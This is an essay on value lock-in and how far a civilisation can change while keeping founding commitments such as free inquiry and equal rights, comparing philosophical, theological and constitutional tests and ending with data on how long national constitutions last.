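# Value lock-in and how far a civilisation can change while keeping its founding commitments

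## What do value lock-in and founding commitments mean?

Value lock-in is an event after which the values that guide a civilisation are very likely to stay within a much smaller range than was possible before. The term comes from writing on the long-run future, where it usually refers to a danger, such as a tyranny that never ends or a moral mistake that nobody can later correct. But good values might last too. A society a million years from now might still honour free inquiry and equal rights, so that anyone may question anything in public and nobody has a lower legal standing by birth. That society might have no nations, no money and no biological humans, or it might have kept the same parliaments and holidays as today. Both versions seem to keep the two commitments, so how much a society can change after lock-in depends on what exactly stays fixed and what "fixed" means.

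### Lock-in and path dependence

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) gives the most careful definition of lock-in. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human.) Before lock-in, there is notable uncertainty about how an important feature of the future will turn out in the long run, but afterwards only a much smaller set of possibilities has more than a trivial probability.

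Suppose ten moral outlooks each have a 10 per cent chance of becoming dominant worldwide. After a war or a treaty, two of them have a 49 per cent chance each, and the other eight share the remaining 2 per cent. This is lock-in, even though nobody can yet tell which of the two will become dominant. Human extinction also counts. Lock-in can even happen without a world government, if many independent groups set out for different parts of space and permanently lose the ability to coordinate.

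Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define lock-in using the probabilities that an extremely well-informed observer would assign. This observer would have watched millions of civilisations like this one, but would still have to treat the weather or the DNA of people not yet born as chance. If the probabilities were someone's personal hunch, whether a civilisation was locked in would depend on who was guessing.

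Their *global value lock-in* applies the same idea to values. Before lock-in, powerful actors might end up adopting many different values. Afterwards, all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller subset, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt values from outside it. The definition covers only the powerful, so a population could go on disagreeing about everything while the values that steer the civilisation stayed the same. Lock-in fixes a range of values, which may be narrow or fairly wide. Permanent lock-in lasts until the civilisation ends, but the term also covers lock-in that ends after millions of years, for instance because aliens arrive.

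The philosopher Toby Ord uses the word differently in *The precipice* (2020), where he sorts existential catastrophes by what gets locked in: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a civilisation stuck in a terrible form. On his definition, as *AGI and Lock-in* quotes it, lock-in happens when key aspects of a civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". To apply this definition, somebody has to say who is able to change what, so it may not be simpler than a claim about probabilities. Suppose a government builds an AI guardian for its constitution and designs it to dislike amendments. The guardian has the power to amend the text but will never want to. It is then unclear whether amendment is almost impossible or just will not happen.

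The philosopher William MacAskill, whose book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) brought value lock-in to a wide readership, now finds the term awkward. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, he notes that "lock-in" suggests a state with no exit, whereas in some of the cases that worry him most, people in power could change their minds and alter society but never do. Defining lock-in as a state that persists works no better, because a loose test for persistence includes cases that nobody would call lock-in, and a strict one excludes a society stuck in an endless cycle of boom and bust. This definition also misses turning points, such as whether the United States or China comes to dominate the world after the arrival of superintelligent AI. MacAskill argues that the outcome might matter for ever, even if the winner's system of government later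 changed beyond recognition.

MacAskill prefers the term *persistent path-dependence*. Path dependence is the lasting influence of early events that could easily have gone otherwise. To count as persistent, an effect must be likely to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime and must predictably change the expected value of the future. He still calls the 2023 definition the best available, but he thinks it describes a large amount of predictable path dependence, with no clear point at which uncertainty stops being "notable" or a reduction becomes "significant". That seems right, but it does little to weaken the definition, because many useful words have imprecise boundaries.

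A more serious fault, which Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman themselves admit, is that the 2023 definition treats two very different societies alike. In one, a ruler seizes control and permanently imposes a personal best guess about how everyone should live. In the other, people have argued about values for ten thousand years and would still listen to a new argument, but very probably will not hear one that changes their minds. The well-informed observer would predict no change in either, so both count as locked in. Ord's definition separates them, because the second society could change its values tomorrow if it saw a reason to. In the second case, there may also be no particular moment when lock-in happens. *AGI and Lock-in* describes, for example, a group that starts out unsure, makes society stable in other ways, and grows more confident of its values over centuries.

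If a society still honours free inquiry after a million years, the definition omits the main thing we would want to know, which is the reason the commitment lasted. Its people may keep it because they still think it is good, or because something prevents them from dropping it. A forecast of stability does not show which explanation is right, so the reasons for the stability need separate attention.

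### Founding commitments and the Enlightenment list

Founding commitments are the principles that a society treats as its basis and uses to judge its own laws and customs. The usual modern examples come from the Enlightenment in eighteenth-century Europe and America. A short working list consists of free public reasoning, toleration, equal rights, government by consent, and the correction of belief by evidence.

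Other lists partly overlap with this one. Israel, in *A Revolution of the Mind*, identifies a radical wing of the movement as the source of democracy, free expression, religious tolerance, individual liberty, the self-determination of peoples, and sexual and racial equality. The psychologist Steven Pinker's popular version, in *Enlightenment Now*, is reason, science, humanism and progress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Enlightenment* entry describes the core as the aspiration to intellectual progress and the belief that such progress can improve human life. The entry adds that Enlightenment thinkers themselves used the word to mean a process of learning to think for oneself, not tied to any period.

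Historians doubt that any such list describes what the people of the time believed. Tomaselli (2025), in *The Enlightenment We Want*, writes that it was fairly easy to say what the Enlightenment stood for when it meant a few authors in Paris. Scholars then added Scotland, Naples and the rest of Europe, and with them the believers, the pessimists and the sceptics about progress, which made a common creed hard to find. The historian J.C.D. Clark goes further and denies that there was a movement at all. Dotsenko (2026), in *The Non-Existent Enlightenment*, summarises his argument that writers of the period used "enlightenment" as a metaphor for insight, mostly in religious contexts, and that "the Enlightenment" as a historical concept arose in nineteenth-century Germany. Pinker, in *Enlightenment Wars*, replies that this sort of objection misses the point, because in his book he argues for the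 four ideals and not for the historical thinkers.

Pinker's reply is good enough for the question of lock-in. A principle can serve as a founding commitment when people measure their laws against it, even if their picture of the founders is partly a later invention. But the history does undermine the idea of a single agreed starting point. Israel (2014), in *Radical Enlightenment*, describes how the American revolutionaries split over what they had founded. John Adams and other conservatives thought the Revolution was strictly political and had ended with victory over Britain in 1783. The radical lecturer Elihu Palmer told a New York audience in 1797 that the American constitutions were better than any before them, and then asked whether anyone would dare to say that they left no room for improvement. Both camps claimed the true spirit of the Revolution, but within fifteen years of the victory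 they disagreed over whether it was a finished settlement or the start of further reform.

### How a civilisation can hold a commitment

It is less obvious that a civilisation can hold values than that a person can. Sandberg (2025), in *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*, separates two accounts of group virtue, which also apply to commitments. On a summative account, a group has a virtue when most of its members have it. On the other account, the virtue belongs to the group's institutions and shared practices. Sandberg's best example is science, where individual researchers are biased and make mistakes, but the community's routines weed out errors, so the community can be more truthful than its members. Stricter versions of this account also require people to aim jointly at the good result, so a market that makes everyone richer has no virtue if nobody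 in it is doing so. A civilisation can remain the same one while its institutions change. Egypt replaced its institutions dynasty by dynasty, and the Meiji Restoration of 1868 transformed Japan while arguably continuing the same civilisation. Sandberg doubts that humanity as a whole can do much to reflect and act as one agent today, given a world of semi-anarchic states, but thinks it may be slowly gaining that capacity. A civilisation holds a commitment securely when both its people and its institutions hold it, since either can lose it over time. Courts might go on enforcing equal rights after people had stopped believing in them, or people might go on believing in equal rights after courts had stopped enforcing them.

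### Laws, principles and rules of change

Commitments also differ in how general they are. The most specific are laws and customs, such as a ban on a certain weapon, a form of marriage or a day of rest. Principles are more general, for example that people may worship as they please or that the law treats everyone alike. A third kind, rules of change, governs how a society may revise its other commitments, such as by voting, amendment or open debate. *AGI and Lock-in* lists several goals that AGI systems could preserve, including reverence for a particular religion, a ban on weapons of mass destruction, and a requirement that civilisation make its future decisions democratically. The first two are a custom and a law. The third is a rule of change, and fixing it has quite different consequences from fixing the other two.

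A society can lock in one commitment and still change much else. Suppose an institution permanently guarantees that people pay reverence to one religion, and guarantees nothing else. The society could hold elections or abolish them, and its law could treat unbelievers as equals or as outcasts. After enough time, the reverence may be a ceremony that nobody connects with belief. If the society instead fixes freedom of conscience, it can replace its parliament with assemblies chosen by lot, abolish private property and later restore it, and rewrite nearly all its statutes. If it fixes only majority voting, voters can quickly repeal freedom of conscience. It has then locked in a procedure, but the rest of its values may be as uncertain as they were before.

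The levels are not fully separate. A permanent right to vote is worth little where nobody may criticise the government, so anyone who wants to lock in democracy must also lock in some freedom of speech. Making a right permanent, in turn, means that voters can never decide that question again. Some commitments also fit no level neatly. *AGI and Lock-in* lists another goal, always doing what a particular group of humans would have wanted, which leaves every law open to revision but permanently fixes whose wishes the laws must follow.

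Rules of change appeal to people who dislike lock-in, partly because such rules seem to answer Kant's objection to one age binding later ones to a fixed creed. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it plausibly good for an institution to resist all change except from a few endorsed sources, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. They warn that building such an institution might require some of the same procedures as locking in something narrower. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill also includes values that contain a procedure for their own revision among those that could persist.

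### Four possible outcomes

A civilisation that starts from Enlightenment commitments could go four ways, extinction aside. One is to stay nearly the same, with its laws, principles and rules of change roughly unchanged. People tend to picture this when they hear "lock-in", and *AGI and Lock-in* describes an extreme route to it, in which an institution halts technological progress, and even philosophy, so that no new situation can put the old values in doubt.

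The civilisation could also keep certain principles or rules of change while nearly everything else varies widely. MacAskill suggests that the American founders may have started something like this, since their liberal values have lasted for 250 years "in modified but recognisable form". The example depends on what counts as "recognisable", and 250 years is only one four-thousandth of a million years.

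A civilisation could also lose its commitments gradually. Value drift is change in values that nobody decided on and that people who held the earlier values would not endorse. For example, a government might suspend a right during an emergency and restore it a little late. The next emergency lasts longer, and eventually people grow up thinking the right applies only in quiet times. No one decided to give it up, and people may still use the old words for the weaker right they have. Those living through such a change can find it hard to distinguish from variation within the commitments.

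The remaining possibility is convergence, in which civilisations end up with similar values whatever values they started from. This could happen through argument, if enough good moral reflection leads everyone to similar conclusions, or through competition. Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, complains that MacAskill's book conflates two processes, one in which a stable power takes over and imposes its values and another in which decentralised competition makes the fittest values the most common. The difference matters for founding commitments because a takeover preserves whatever the winner believed, whereas long competition would favour the same values regardless of who believed what at the start.

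Sandberg calls it a bold claim that all mature civilisations come to behave alike, and points out that past ones differed greatly in values and strategy even when they faced similar problems. But that record covers only a few thousand years, so it is weak evidence about the next million. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman leave the possibility open. They concede that if every institution that took philosophy seriously reached similar conclusions, their thesis that many different value systems could be made to last would no longer hold. Only institutions that refused to pursue some questions could keep distinct values, and a society founded on free inquiry could not do this without giving up one of its founding commitments.

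## When has a founding commitment been kept, and when has it been replaced?

Closing some questions for ever would plainly break a commitment to free inquiry, but most changes are harder to judge. In 1776 the American Declaration of Independence stated that all men are created equal, in a country where roughly one person in five was enslaved and almost no woman could vote. Americans abolished slavery in 1865 and barred the states from denying women the vote in 1920. Each time, reformers said the change finally kept the founding promise, while opponents said it destroyed what the founders had built. Both sides quoted the founders, so people could not tell which side was right from the quotations alone.

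### A shared idea and rival accounts of it

In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagines a parent who, with some examples in mind, tells the children not to treat other people unfairly. If a child later showed that something the parent had always thought fair was in fact unfair, the parent would say that the instruction had covered this case all along, not that it had changed. Dworkin calls the general idea of fairness a *concept*, and any particular account of what fairness requires a *conception*. The parent laid down the concept. Dworkin reads the broad clauses of the American constitution in the same way. On his reading, the framers banned all cruel punishments, including any that they did not themselves find cruel, so a judge may find the death penalty cruel although they used it.

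On this view, a change keeps a commitment when it rests on a better conception of the same concept. Somebody still has to judge which conception is better, and whether it is a conception of that concept at all. Dworkin's later book *Law's Empire* (1986) compares judges to novelists who write a book together, each adding a chapter in turn. Every new chapter has to fit the story so far and make the whole as good as it can be. This rules out a chapter that ignores the plot, which would begin a different book, but two honest writers may still disagree about what the story has been about.

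The philosopher W.B. Gallie, in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), explains why such disagreements may never end and why they need not come from confusion. He imagines a championship with no points or judges, in a game similar to skittles. One team relies on speed, another on direction, others on swerve or spin, and each team's supporters call it the true champions. They are still talking about the same championship because every team learnt its style by imitating and adapting the play of one earlier team, which Gallie calls the exemplar. All the rivals accept that the exemplar played the game properly, but they disagree about what made its play so good.

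Gallie sets seven conditions for an essentially contested concept. People must use the word to praise an achievement, the achievement must have several parts, and people must be able to rank those parts differently. New circumstances must be able to modify the achievement in ways nobody can predict. Each side must also know that others dispute its use of the word. A confusion between two ideas that share a name could meet these five conditions, so Gallie adds two more. The rivals must all accept the authority of an original exemplar, and it must be plausible that their rivalry sustains or develops the exemplar's achievement as well as anything could.

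Democracy is one of Gallie's examples, and its exemplar is a long tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality. People may disagree about whether democracy is mainly the power of a majority to choose and remove governments, equal access to office, or constant participation by citizens. Gallie thinks no side has an exclusive right to the word. He calls the Western belief that removable governments are indispensable "confused", because a society with much equality and participation might respond to public opinion without them. He is also unsure that democracy meets his last condition, since quarrels over the word may do more to worsen conflict between nations than to improve any government.

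We can therefore use Gallie's account to tell when somebody has stopped playing the game, by rejecting the exemplar or silencing the other teams, but not which of the remaining teams plays best. Gallie denies that any general principle could settle that.

### Growth, corruption and reform from within

Theologians had met the same difficulty much earlier. The Catholic Church of the nineteenth century taught many things that the first Christians had never put into words, and Protestants called these additions corruptions. John Henry Newman, in *Genuine Developments Contrasted with Corruptions*, a chapter of the *Essay on the Development of Christian Doctrine* that he published in 1845, the year he became a Catholic, offered seven signs of a true development. He later altered the arrangement of the book, and the Newman Reader text, from the revised edition of 1878, gives them in this order:

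- Preservation of type: the essential character stays, as a grown animal keeps the make it was born with.
- Continuity of principles: doctrines grow, but the principles that direct their growth do not change.
- Power of assimilation: the idea absorbs material from outside without breaking up.
- Logical sequence: looking back, people can see that the later teaching followed from the earlier.
- Anticipation of its future: scattered hints of the later form appear early.
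- Conservative action upon its past: the new part protects the old and adds to it, and does not reverse it.
- Chronic vigour: a true development lasts and stays active, whereas a corruption runs its course quickly.

Newman thought appearances were a poor guide to whether a founding commitment had been kept. Augustus turned the Roman republic into a monarchy while holding the old republican offices, so a real change looked small. Three centuries later, Diocletian put on a diadem and surrounded himself with a court, which looked like a great change but altered little. Refusing to change can also be a corruption, as with the Samaritans, who seemed the most faithful because they accepted the Law of Moses but would not add the Prophets to it. By the same standard, a society that kept the institutions of 1790 exactly as they were for a million years might fail to keep its founding commitments.

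A development can show Newman's signs of faithfulness without being good. He describes how Lutheranism moved by orderly steps into what he regarded as infidel philosophy, and he counts this as a faithful development of Luther's original idea. He also distrusts formal safeguards. Presbyterians kept their theology in Scotland, where the law made ministers subscribe to it, but lost it elsewhere, and he takes this as evidence that a living idea needs less protection than a weak one. Law and Religion Forum's *Newman on the Development of Doctrine* (2023) recommends his signs for thinking about tradition and change in American law.

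In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), the literary scholar C.S. Lewis distinguishes a real advance within traditional morality, which he calls the *Tao* and finds in all civilisations, from a mere innovation. Confucius taught people not to do to others what they would not like done to themselves. Lewis considers the Christian rule, to do as you would be done by, an advance because anyone who accepted the old rule would recognise the new one as an extension of it, and nobody who rejected the old rule could see a reason for the new. A follower of Confucius might think the Christian rule goes too far, but would not find it alien. Lewis considers Nietzsche's ethics an innovation because they can attract only someone who is ready to throw the old morality away.

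Lewis also says that a legitimate reformer argues by showing that a precept conflicts with one its defenders think more fundamental, or that it fails to express the judgement it is supposed to express. The reformer may not demand that the whole morality be justified from nothing. That restriction fits badly with Enlightenment commitments, because free inquiry includes the freedom to ask why anyone should value free inquiry, and Lewis thinks an open mind about ultimate foundations is idiocy. A free society can use his test to recognise an advance, but it cannot forbid people to question its foundations.

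### A tradition as an argument

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre thought that continuing disagreement was the sign that a tradition is alive. Washofsky, in *Re-examining progressive halakhah*, quotes his definition of a tradition as "an argument extended through time" in which people define and redefine certain fundamental agreements. They do so partly in conflict with outside critics and partly in debate among themselves about what the agreements mean. *MacIntyre Narrative Rationality and Faith* (2001) explains that authoritative texts and voices provide the starting point this argument needs and the resources for carrying it further.

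In Alasdair MacIntyre's account, the members of a university in good order are always arguing about what a university ought to be. Waggish's *Alasdair MacIntyre on Tradition* quotes him as saying that a tradition is "always dying or dead" once it becomes Burkean, meaning that people value it for its stability and set it against reason. On this view, locking in a full set of institutions would destroy the tradition it was meant to preserve.

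The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Philosophy of Alasdair MacIntyre* notes that MacIntyre considered the Enlightenment a mistake, which makes him an odd ally for anyone hoping to preserve it. But he also argued that liberalism, which set out to escape tradition, had become one. Its debates about liberty and equality, with their own canonical texts, fit his definition of a tradition well. His account is weak as a test of whether a commitment has been kept, because an argument can survive almost any outcome. If people were still debating equality under a hereditary aristocracy, the tradition might be healthy even though the commitment to equality had been lost.

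### What a power to amend cannot do

Courts in several countries have had to rule on a legal version of this question. Constitution-makers often entrench rules, which means making them harder to change than ordinary rules, or impossible to change lawfully. The strongest form of entrenchment is an unamendable clause, which about half of recent constitutions contain. The best known is Article 79(3) of Germany's 1949 Basic Law, written with the failure of the Weimar Republic in mind. It forbids amendments that affect human dignity, the division of the country into federal states, or the basic principles that make Germany a democratic and social federal state (Garlicki and Roznai, *Introduction*, 2019).

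India's constitution does not expressly put any of its provisions beyond amendment. In *Kesavananda Bharati* (1973), the head of a Hindu monastery in Kerala challenged land reforms and the constitutional amendments that shielded them from the courts. The Supreme Court held by seven votes to six that Parliament could amend any part of the constitution but could not destroy its *basic structure*. The judges in the majority gave different lists of what that structure contained, though they usually included democracy and the supremacy of the constitution. One of them, H.R. Khanna, quoted the German scholar Dietrich Conrad, who had argued that an amending body cannot remove the pillars that support its own authority.

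The constitutional lawyer Yaniv Roznai builds a general theory on this thought in *Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendments* (2017). He argues that the people have the power to make a constitution, and that they entrust a smaller power, the power to amend it, to a parliament or some other body that acts as their agent. An agent appointed to look after something has no authority to destroy it. Every constitution also rests on a few principles, its *constitutional identity*, without which it would be a different constitution. A parliament that removed them would be founding a new state under the name of an amendment, which it has no authority to do. It may make any number of other changes. Roznai borrows the philosopher Joseph Raz's comparison to a house that its owners have repaired and extended for two hundred years and that is still the same house.

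The theory covers who may make a change as well as what has changed. The people can still give up their constitution's identity, but they must do so as founders rather than through the amendment procedure. Roznai uses this point in *Necrocracy or Democracy?* to answer critics who say that unamendable rules let the dead govern the living and give judges the final say. The answer is only partial, because somebody has to recognise when the people are acting as founders, and the theory provides no fixed procedure for doing so.

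A change of identity can also be for the better. Hungary left communism by amending its 1949 constitution, and Chile moved from dictatorship to democracy in a similar way. Roznai regards both as new constitutional orders made under the old amendment rules, and he worries about the confusion this caused, but few people would want either country to have kept its old identity.

### The tests on five cases

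The table applies each account to the same changes. Most of the verdicts are inferences, since Newman wrote mainly about Christian doctrine and Roznai about constitutional amendments. The verdicts are based on the working list of Enlightenment values, from free public reasoning to the correction of belief by evidence.

| Change | Dworkin | Gallie | Newman | Lewis | MacIntyre | Roznai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
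| Abolition of slavery | Kept | Kept | Mostly kept, but it reversed settled law | Kept | Kept | Depends on whether slavery was part of the identity |
| Votes for women | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Classical to social liberalism | Kept, as a rival conception | No verdict between the rivals | Disputed | Disputed | Kept while the argument continues | Kept |
| A majority votes to end elections | Replaced | Replaced if it also ends the contest | Replaced | Replaced | Replaced if it also ends debate | Replaced, and no amendment can do it |
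| Wise guardians rule a contented people | Replaced | Replaced | Replaced, though long survival would count in its favour | Replaced if the guardians manufacture people's values | Replaced | Replaced, even if the people chose it |

Abolition does well as a case of a kept commitment, largely because the abolitionists argued from the founding commitment itself. In the *Dred Scott* case of 1857, Chief Justice Roger Taney wrote that the Declaration's framers could not have meant to include black people, since their conduct would then have contradicted their words. Abraham Lincoln answered that summer that the framers knew equality did not exist and that they had no power to create it at once. He said they had set a standard for a free society to keep approaching. Lincoln's reading is very close to Dworkin's example of the parent who tells his children to treat others fairly.

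Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, told a white audience in 1852 that the Fourth of July was their holiday and not his, and then used its principles to condemn them. He had once followed the abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison in reading the Constitution as pro-slavery, but had changed his mind by then. His speech does what Lewis wants from a reformer, because it argues against slavery from a principle that slavery's defenders claimed to value more.

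Abolition also had early hints of the kind that Newman looks for. Vermont's constitution of 1777 outlawed adult slavery, and in the same year Prince Hall and other black petitioners asked the Massachusetts legislature for freedom as a natural right. But abolition is hard to reconcile with Newman's rule that a true development "corroborates, not corrects" what came before, because it cancelled a constitutional duty to return people who had escaped slavery. It passes this test only if the commitment it conserved was the Declaration, at the expense of parts of the Constitution.

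In Roznai's theory, too, the answer depends on whether slavery was one of the pillars of the 1787 Constitution. If it was, its abolition in 1865 was a second founding in the form of an amendment. The Constitution let the slave trade continue until 1808 and barred any amendment to that permission before then. In 1861 Congress even approved the Corwin Amendment, which would have forbidden Congress ever to abolish slavery in the states. The states never ratified it, and Roznai argues that it could not have been permanent anyway, because an amendment cannot make itself unamendable.

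The accounts agree that votes for women kept the founding commitment to government by consent. The Seneca Falls convention of 1848 rewrote the Declaration to cover "all men and women", and the reform widened the group whose consent counted without changing why consent mattered. Opponents mostly complained that it went too far, which is how Lewis expects a person to resist a real advance. The continuity was less obvious at the time. In *Leser v. Garnett* (1922), Maryland voters argued that so large an addition to the electorate went beyond the power to amend the Constitution. The Supreme Court disagreed, but the case shows that people can use an argument from constitutional identity against a change that almost everyone later sees as fulfilling that identity.

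Classical liberals wanted the state to protect property and contracts and otherwise leave people alone. From the 1880s the philosopher T.H. Green and his successors argued that freedom also requires education, health and some bargaining power, so a liberal state should regulate factories and tax the rich. Dworkin's distinction is easy to apply here, since these are two conceptions of liberty. Gallie describes a similar disagreement about social justice, in which one side wants people to receive what they merit and the other wants a decent life for all who co-operate. He thinks any morality worthy of the name contains both ideas, and he offers no way to choose between them.

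Lewis's test gives different answers depending on who applies it. Many older liberals came to accept Green's argument as an extension of their own. But Herbert Spencer, the best-known classical liberal of the day, found the new Liberals' programme alien, and wrote in 1884 that they were a new kind of Tory. *Kesavananda* was partly a dispute of this sort, and the property owner largely lost. The court upheld most of the amendments. In 1978 India removed the right to property from its list of fundamental rights, and in the court's view it kept the same constitutional order.

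When a majority votes to end elections, it uses one part of democracy to destroy another. Lewis describes this kind of mistake as snatching at a single precept and riding it to death. The logician Kurt Gödel, while preparing for his American citizenship hearing, told a friend that he had found a legal way for somebody to become dictator under the Constitution. He left no record of what it was, but Roznai reports that scholars suspect he meant the power to amend.

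Gallie's doubt about removable governments bears on whether a democracy could give up elections. Suppose that seventy per cent of voters decide to replace elections with assemblies that citizens join by lot for a year at a time. Citizens would still take part and have an equal chance of office, and they could reverse the decision. On two of Gallie's three descriptions this would still be a democracy, and perhaps a better one. If the same majority instead handed power permanently to one party, the vote would also end the contest over what democracy means, and Gallie's defence of that contest would no longer apply. Whether people can still reverse their decisions matters most, and elections are one way to ensure that they can.

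The case of the guardians is the hardest to judge with confidence, because nobody in it complains. Suppose the guardians abolish poverty and war, pursue science with great success, and allow no one to replace them. They could satisfy all four of Pinker's ideals, including science and progress, and fail only because the working list also includes government by consent. Someone therefore has to decide which commitments are the founding ones before applying any test, since none of the tests under consideration settles that question.

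In his closing chapter (put online by Distributed Proofreaders Canada, 2015), Lewis gives a reason to resist the guardians that does not depend on the list. He imagines *Conditioners* who can produce whatever conscience they like in later generations. At first they may believe that they serve humanity and have a duty to do it good. But they know they could just as easily produce a different idea of duty, so duty cannot guide their choice. Their subjects may be happy, but Lewis calls them "artefacts". Older teachers, by contrast, passed on a morality that bound them too. The objection would not apply to guardians who were bound by the same morality as everyone else, though they would still have ended self-government.

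### Whose equality?

The philosopher Charles Mills, in *The Racial Contract* (1997), disputes the assumption behind the favourable verdict on abolition, that exclusion was a lapse from the founding commitments. Social contract theories describe free and equal persons who agree to set up a state. Mills argues that the agreement that shaped the modern world was among white people, who recognised each other as persons and treated everybody else as something less. Even Kant, a central theorist of equal human dignity, ranked the races. On this view, exclusion was one of the terms of the founding commitments, because "persons" had never covered everyone.

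If that is right, Dworkin's parent is the wrong comparison, because that parent gives a general instruction, "be fair", and applies it badly by overlooking a case. A closer comparison is a parent who says "be fair to one another" and means only the family. A child who is fair to strangers has then adopted a new instruction, and abolition would likewise replace the founding commitment with a better one.

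Evidence from the time is mixed. Alexander Stephens, vice-president of the Confederacy, said in 1861 that Jefferson and most leading statesmen of his generation had believed slavery was wrong in principle. He called this belief an error that rested on the assumption that the races were equal, and said the new government rested on the opposite idea. Stephens had every reason to present the Confederacy as a fresh start, but a defender of slavery who wanted the founders on his side would not have said this lightly. Taney, who was on the same side of the slavery question, had read the founders as Mills does.

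Mills is surely right about the practice and about much of the theory. The best reply to him is that people other than the founders also took part in the founding. Prince Hall, petitioning the year after the Declaration, read natural rights as belonging to everyone. A universal commitment and a racial one existed side by side from the start, often in the same documents, and abolition kept the first by defeating the second. But anyone who makes this reply must give up the important idea that there was a single founding commitment that gradually unfolded. Mills himself still saw value in liberal ideals, and in later work he defended a "black radical liberalism" that would rebuild them around correcting racial injustice.

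### Does a loose principle exclude anything?

One objection is that this makes founding commitments too easy to keep. If equality was compatible with slavery in 1790 and with its abolition in 1865, and liberty with both the unregulated factory and the welfare state, then a society can honour its commitments whatever it does. Calling a concept essentially contested can make this problem worse. Karklina (2022) observes that people are tempted to apply the label to human dignity because it relieves them of the pressure to define it. A promise to respect dignity for a million years would commit a civilisation to very little if it never said what dignity was.

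But some changes fail on every account. One is Stephens's Confederacy, judged by the Declaration's commitment to equality. It offered no conception of equal rights for all, rejected the exemplar by name, and reversed the principle it inherited, and nobody who started from human equality could have reached it by extending the idea. It also founded a new state. Guardians who condition people to be unable to question them also fail on every account, because they end both the argument and the consent. These failures have nothing to do with how far the changes depart from the customs of 1776. A society of digital minds with no nations or money might pass where an agrarian republic that kept those customs had failed.

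This is less reassuring than it sounds, because few people who want to replace a commitment announce it as Stephens did. Augustus, for example, kept the consuls while replacing the republic with one-man rule. Most of the tests also work best in hindsight. Gallie says nobody can predict which modifications of a contested idea will prove proper, and the winners of a dispute will usually describe their victory as a development. Lewis's test offers some protection against this because anyone can apply it before the outcome is known, by checking whether the argument for a change persuades people who hold the old commitment and have nothing to gain from the change.

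A loose principle can also exclude too much. In 2019 Slovakia's Constitutional Court struck down a constitutional amendment for the first time. The amendment concerned security clearances for judges, as Garlicki and Roznai recount. The constitution contained no unamendable clause, but the court found that it had an implicit core of democracy and the rule of law, which the amendment violated. If judges can derive so specific a limit from so general a principle, they might derive almost any limit from it, including ones that protect judges.

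A society could instead write down exactly what its commitments forbid. Portugal did something like this after its revolution. Its 1976 constitution listed principles that no amendment could change, including collective ownership of the means of production. In 1989 the Portuguese amended the list to remove that principle.

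## How long have founding rules lasted, and how much changed under them?

Collective ownership was an unamendable principle of Portuguese law for thirteen years, and ordinary national constitutions last only a little longer. Constitutions are good evidence of how long founding rules last because there are specific dates when they take effect and when governments replace or suspend them. But these lifespans need careful interpretation, because a commitment can continue after its text is replaced or be abandoned while the text is still in force.

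### The lifespans of constitutions

Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, tried to record every constitution of every independent state since 1789, leaving out the United Kingdom. They found 792 up to 2006. Governments had replaced 518 of these and formally suspended 82, and the other 192 were still in force. The study counts a change as an amendment, however large, if those in power follow the existing amendment procedure, and as a replacement if they ignore it. The United States Constitution therefore counts as a replacement for the Articles of Confederation, because the delegates in Philadelphia disregarded the Articles' rules for revision.

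The distinction between amending and replacing a constitution matches how much its content changes fairly well. In a comparison of texts on 92 features, the text after a year with amendments correlated with the old one at 0.98, while a replacement correlated with its predecessor at 0.53. There are exceptions, such as South Korea, which has several times rewritten its whole constitution by amendment.

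Estimates of how long constitutions last range from eight to nineteen years, all from the same project. They differ mostly in how they treat constitutions still in force. If a country adopted a constitution in 1995 and somebody counts in 2005, a simple average records a lifespan of ten years, although the constitution may last another century. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, records only that it lasted at least ten. A 2006 draft by Elkins and colleagues gives simple figures, and their book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), gives a prediction from a survival model.

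| Figure | What it measures | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| 8 years | Median lifespan of 736 constitutions, apparently by simple count | 2006 draft |
| 14.9 years | Mean lifespan of the same 736 | 2006 draft |
| 17 years | Mean lifespan of 792 constitutions | 2007 paper |
| 18 years | Age by which half of constitutions are likely to have ended, from a survival curve | 2007 paper |
| 19 years | Predicted life expectancy | 2009 book |
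| 9 years | Age that "only half" of constitutions pass | Publisher's description of the book |

The figure of nine is probably a misprint, since the University of Illinois's page for the book has the same description with "nineteen" instead. The mean of 17 is unlikely to come from the survival curve, because 19 per cent of constitutions on that curve reach the age of fifty, which would pull the mean well above 17. The best single estimate of how long a new constitution is likely to last is the nineteen years reported in the book's *Conclusion*. Thomas Jefferson proposed the same term for every constitution.

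How long constitutions last varies widely. In the 2007 paper, they lasted a mean of 32 years in Western Europe, 12.4 in Latin America and 10.2 in Africa, and about 7 per cent lasted less than two years. The risk of a constitution ending stays high for several decades and seems to fall after that, though the estimated peak differs between successive versions of the project. Even old constitutions can be replaced, as Sweden's was in 1974 after 165 years.

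Elkins and colleagues also found that constitutions written up to the First World War lasted 21 years on average, while later ones lasted only 12. Jones (2025), in *Post-WWII Constitutional Downturn?*, finds that constitutions in some regions have instead become longer-lived. Spain went through eleven constitutions before 1945, which lasted about 12 years each, but has had only two since. Replacing the constitution has become rare, at least in rich, settled democracies. None of the 25 countries he groups as Western Europe and North America has written a new one this century. The two findings are compatible because Jones leaves out Africa and Asia, where many new states wrote constitutions after 1945, and has nearly two more decades of data.

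### When the text and the regime part company

How long a constitution lasts is an unreliable measure of how long its commitments last, because governments often change one without the other. According to the 2007 paper, only about half of all constitutional replacements came within three years of a change towards or away from democracy. The Dominican Republic wrote 29 constitutions from 1844 onwards, but its rulers were authoritarian for most of that time. Chile, by contrast, returned to democracy under an amended version of its 1980 constitution, which General Pinochet's government had produced to give his dictatorship a legal form.

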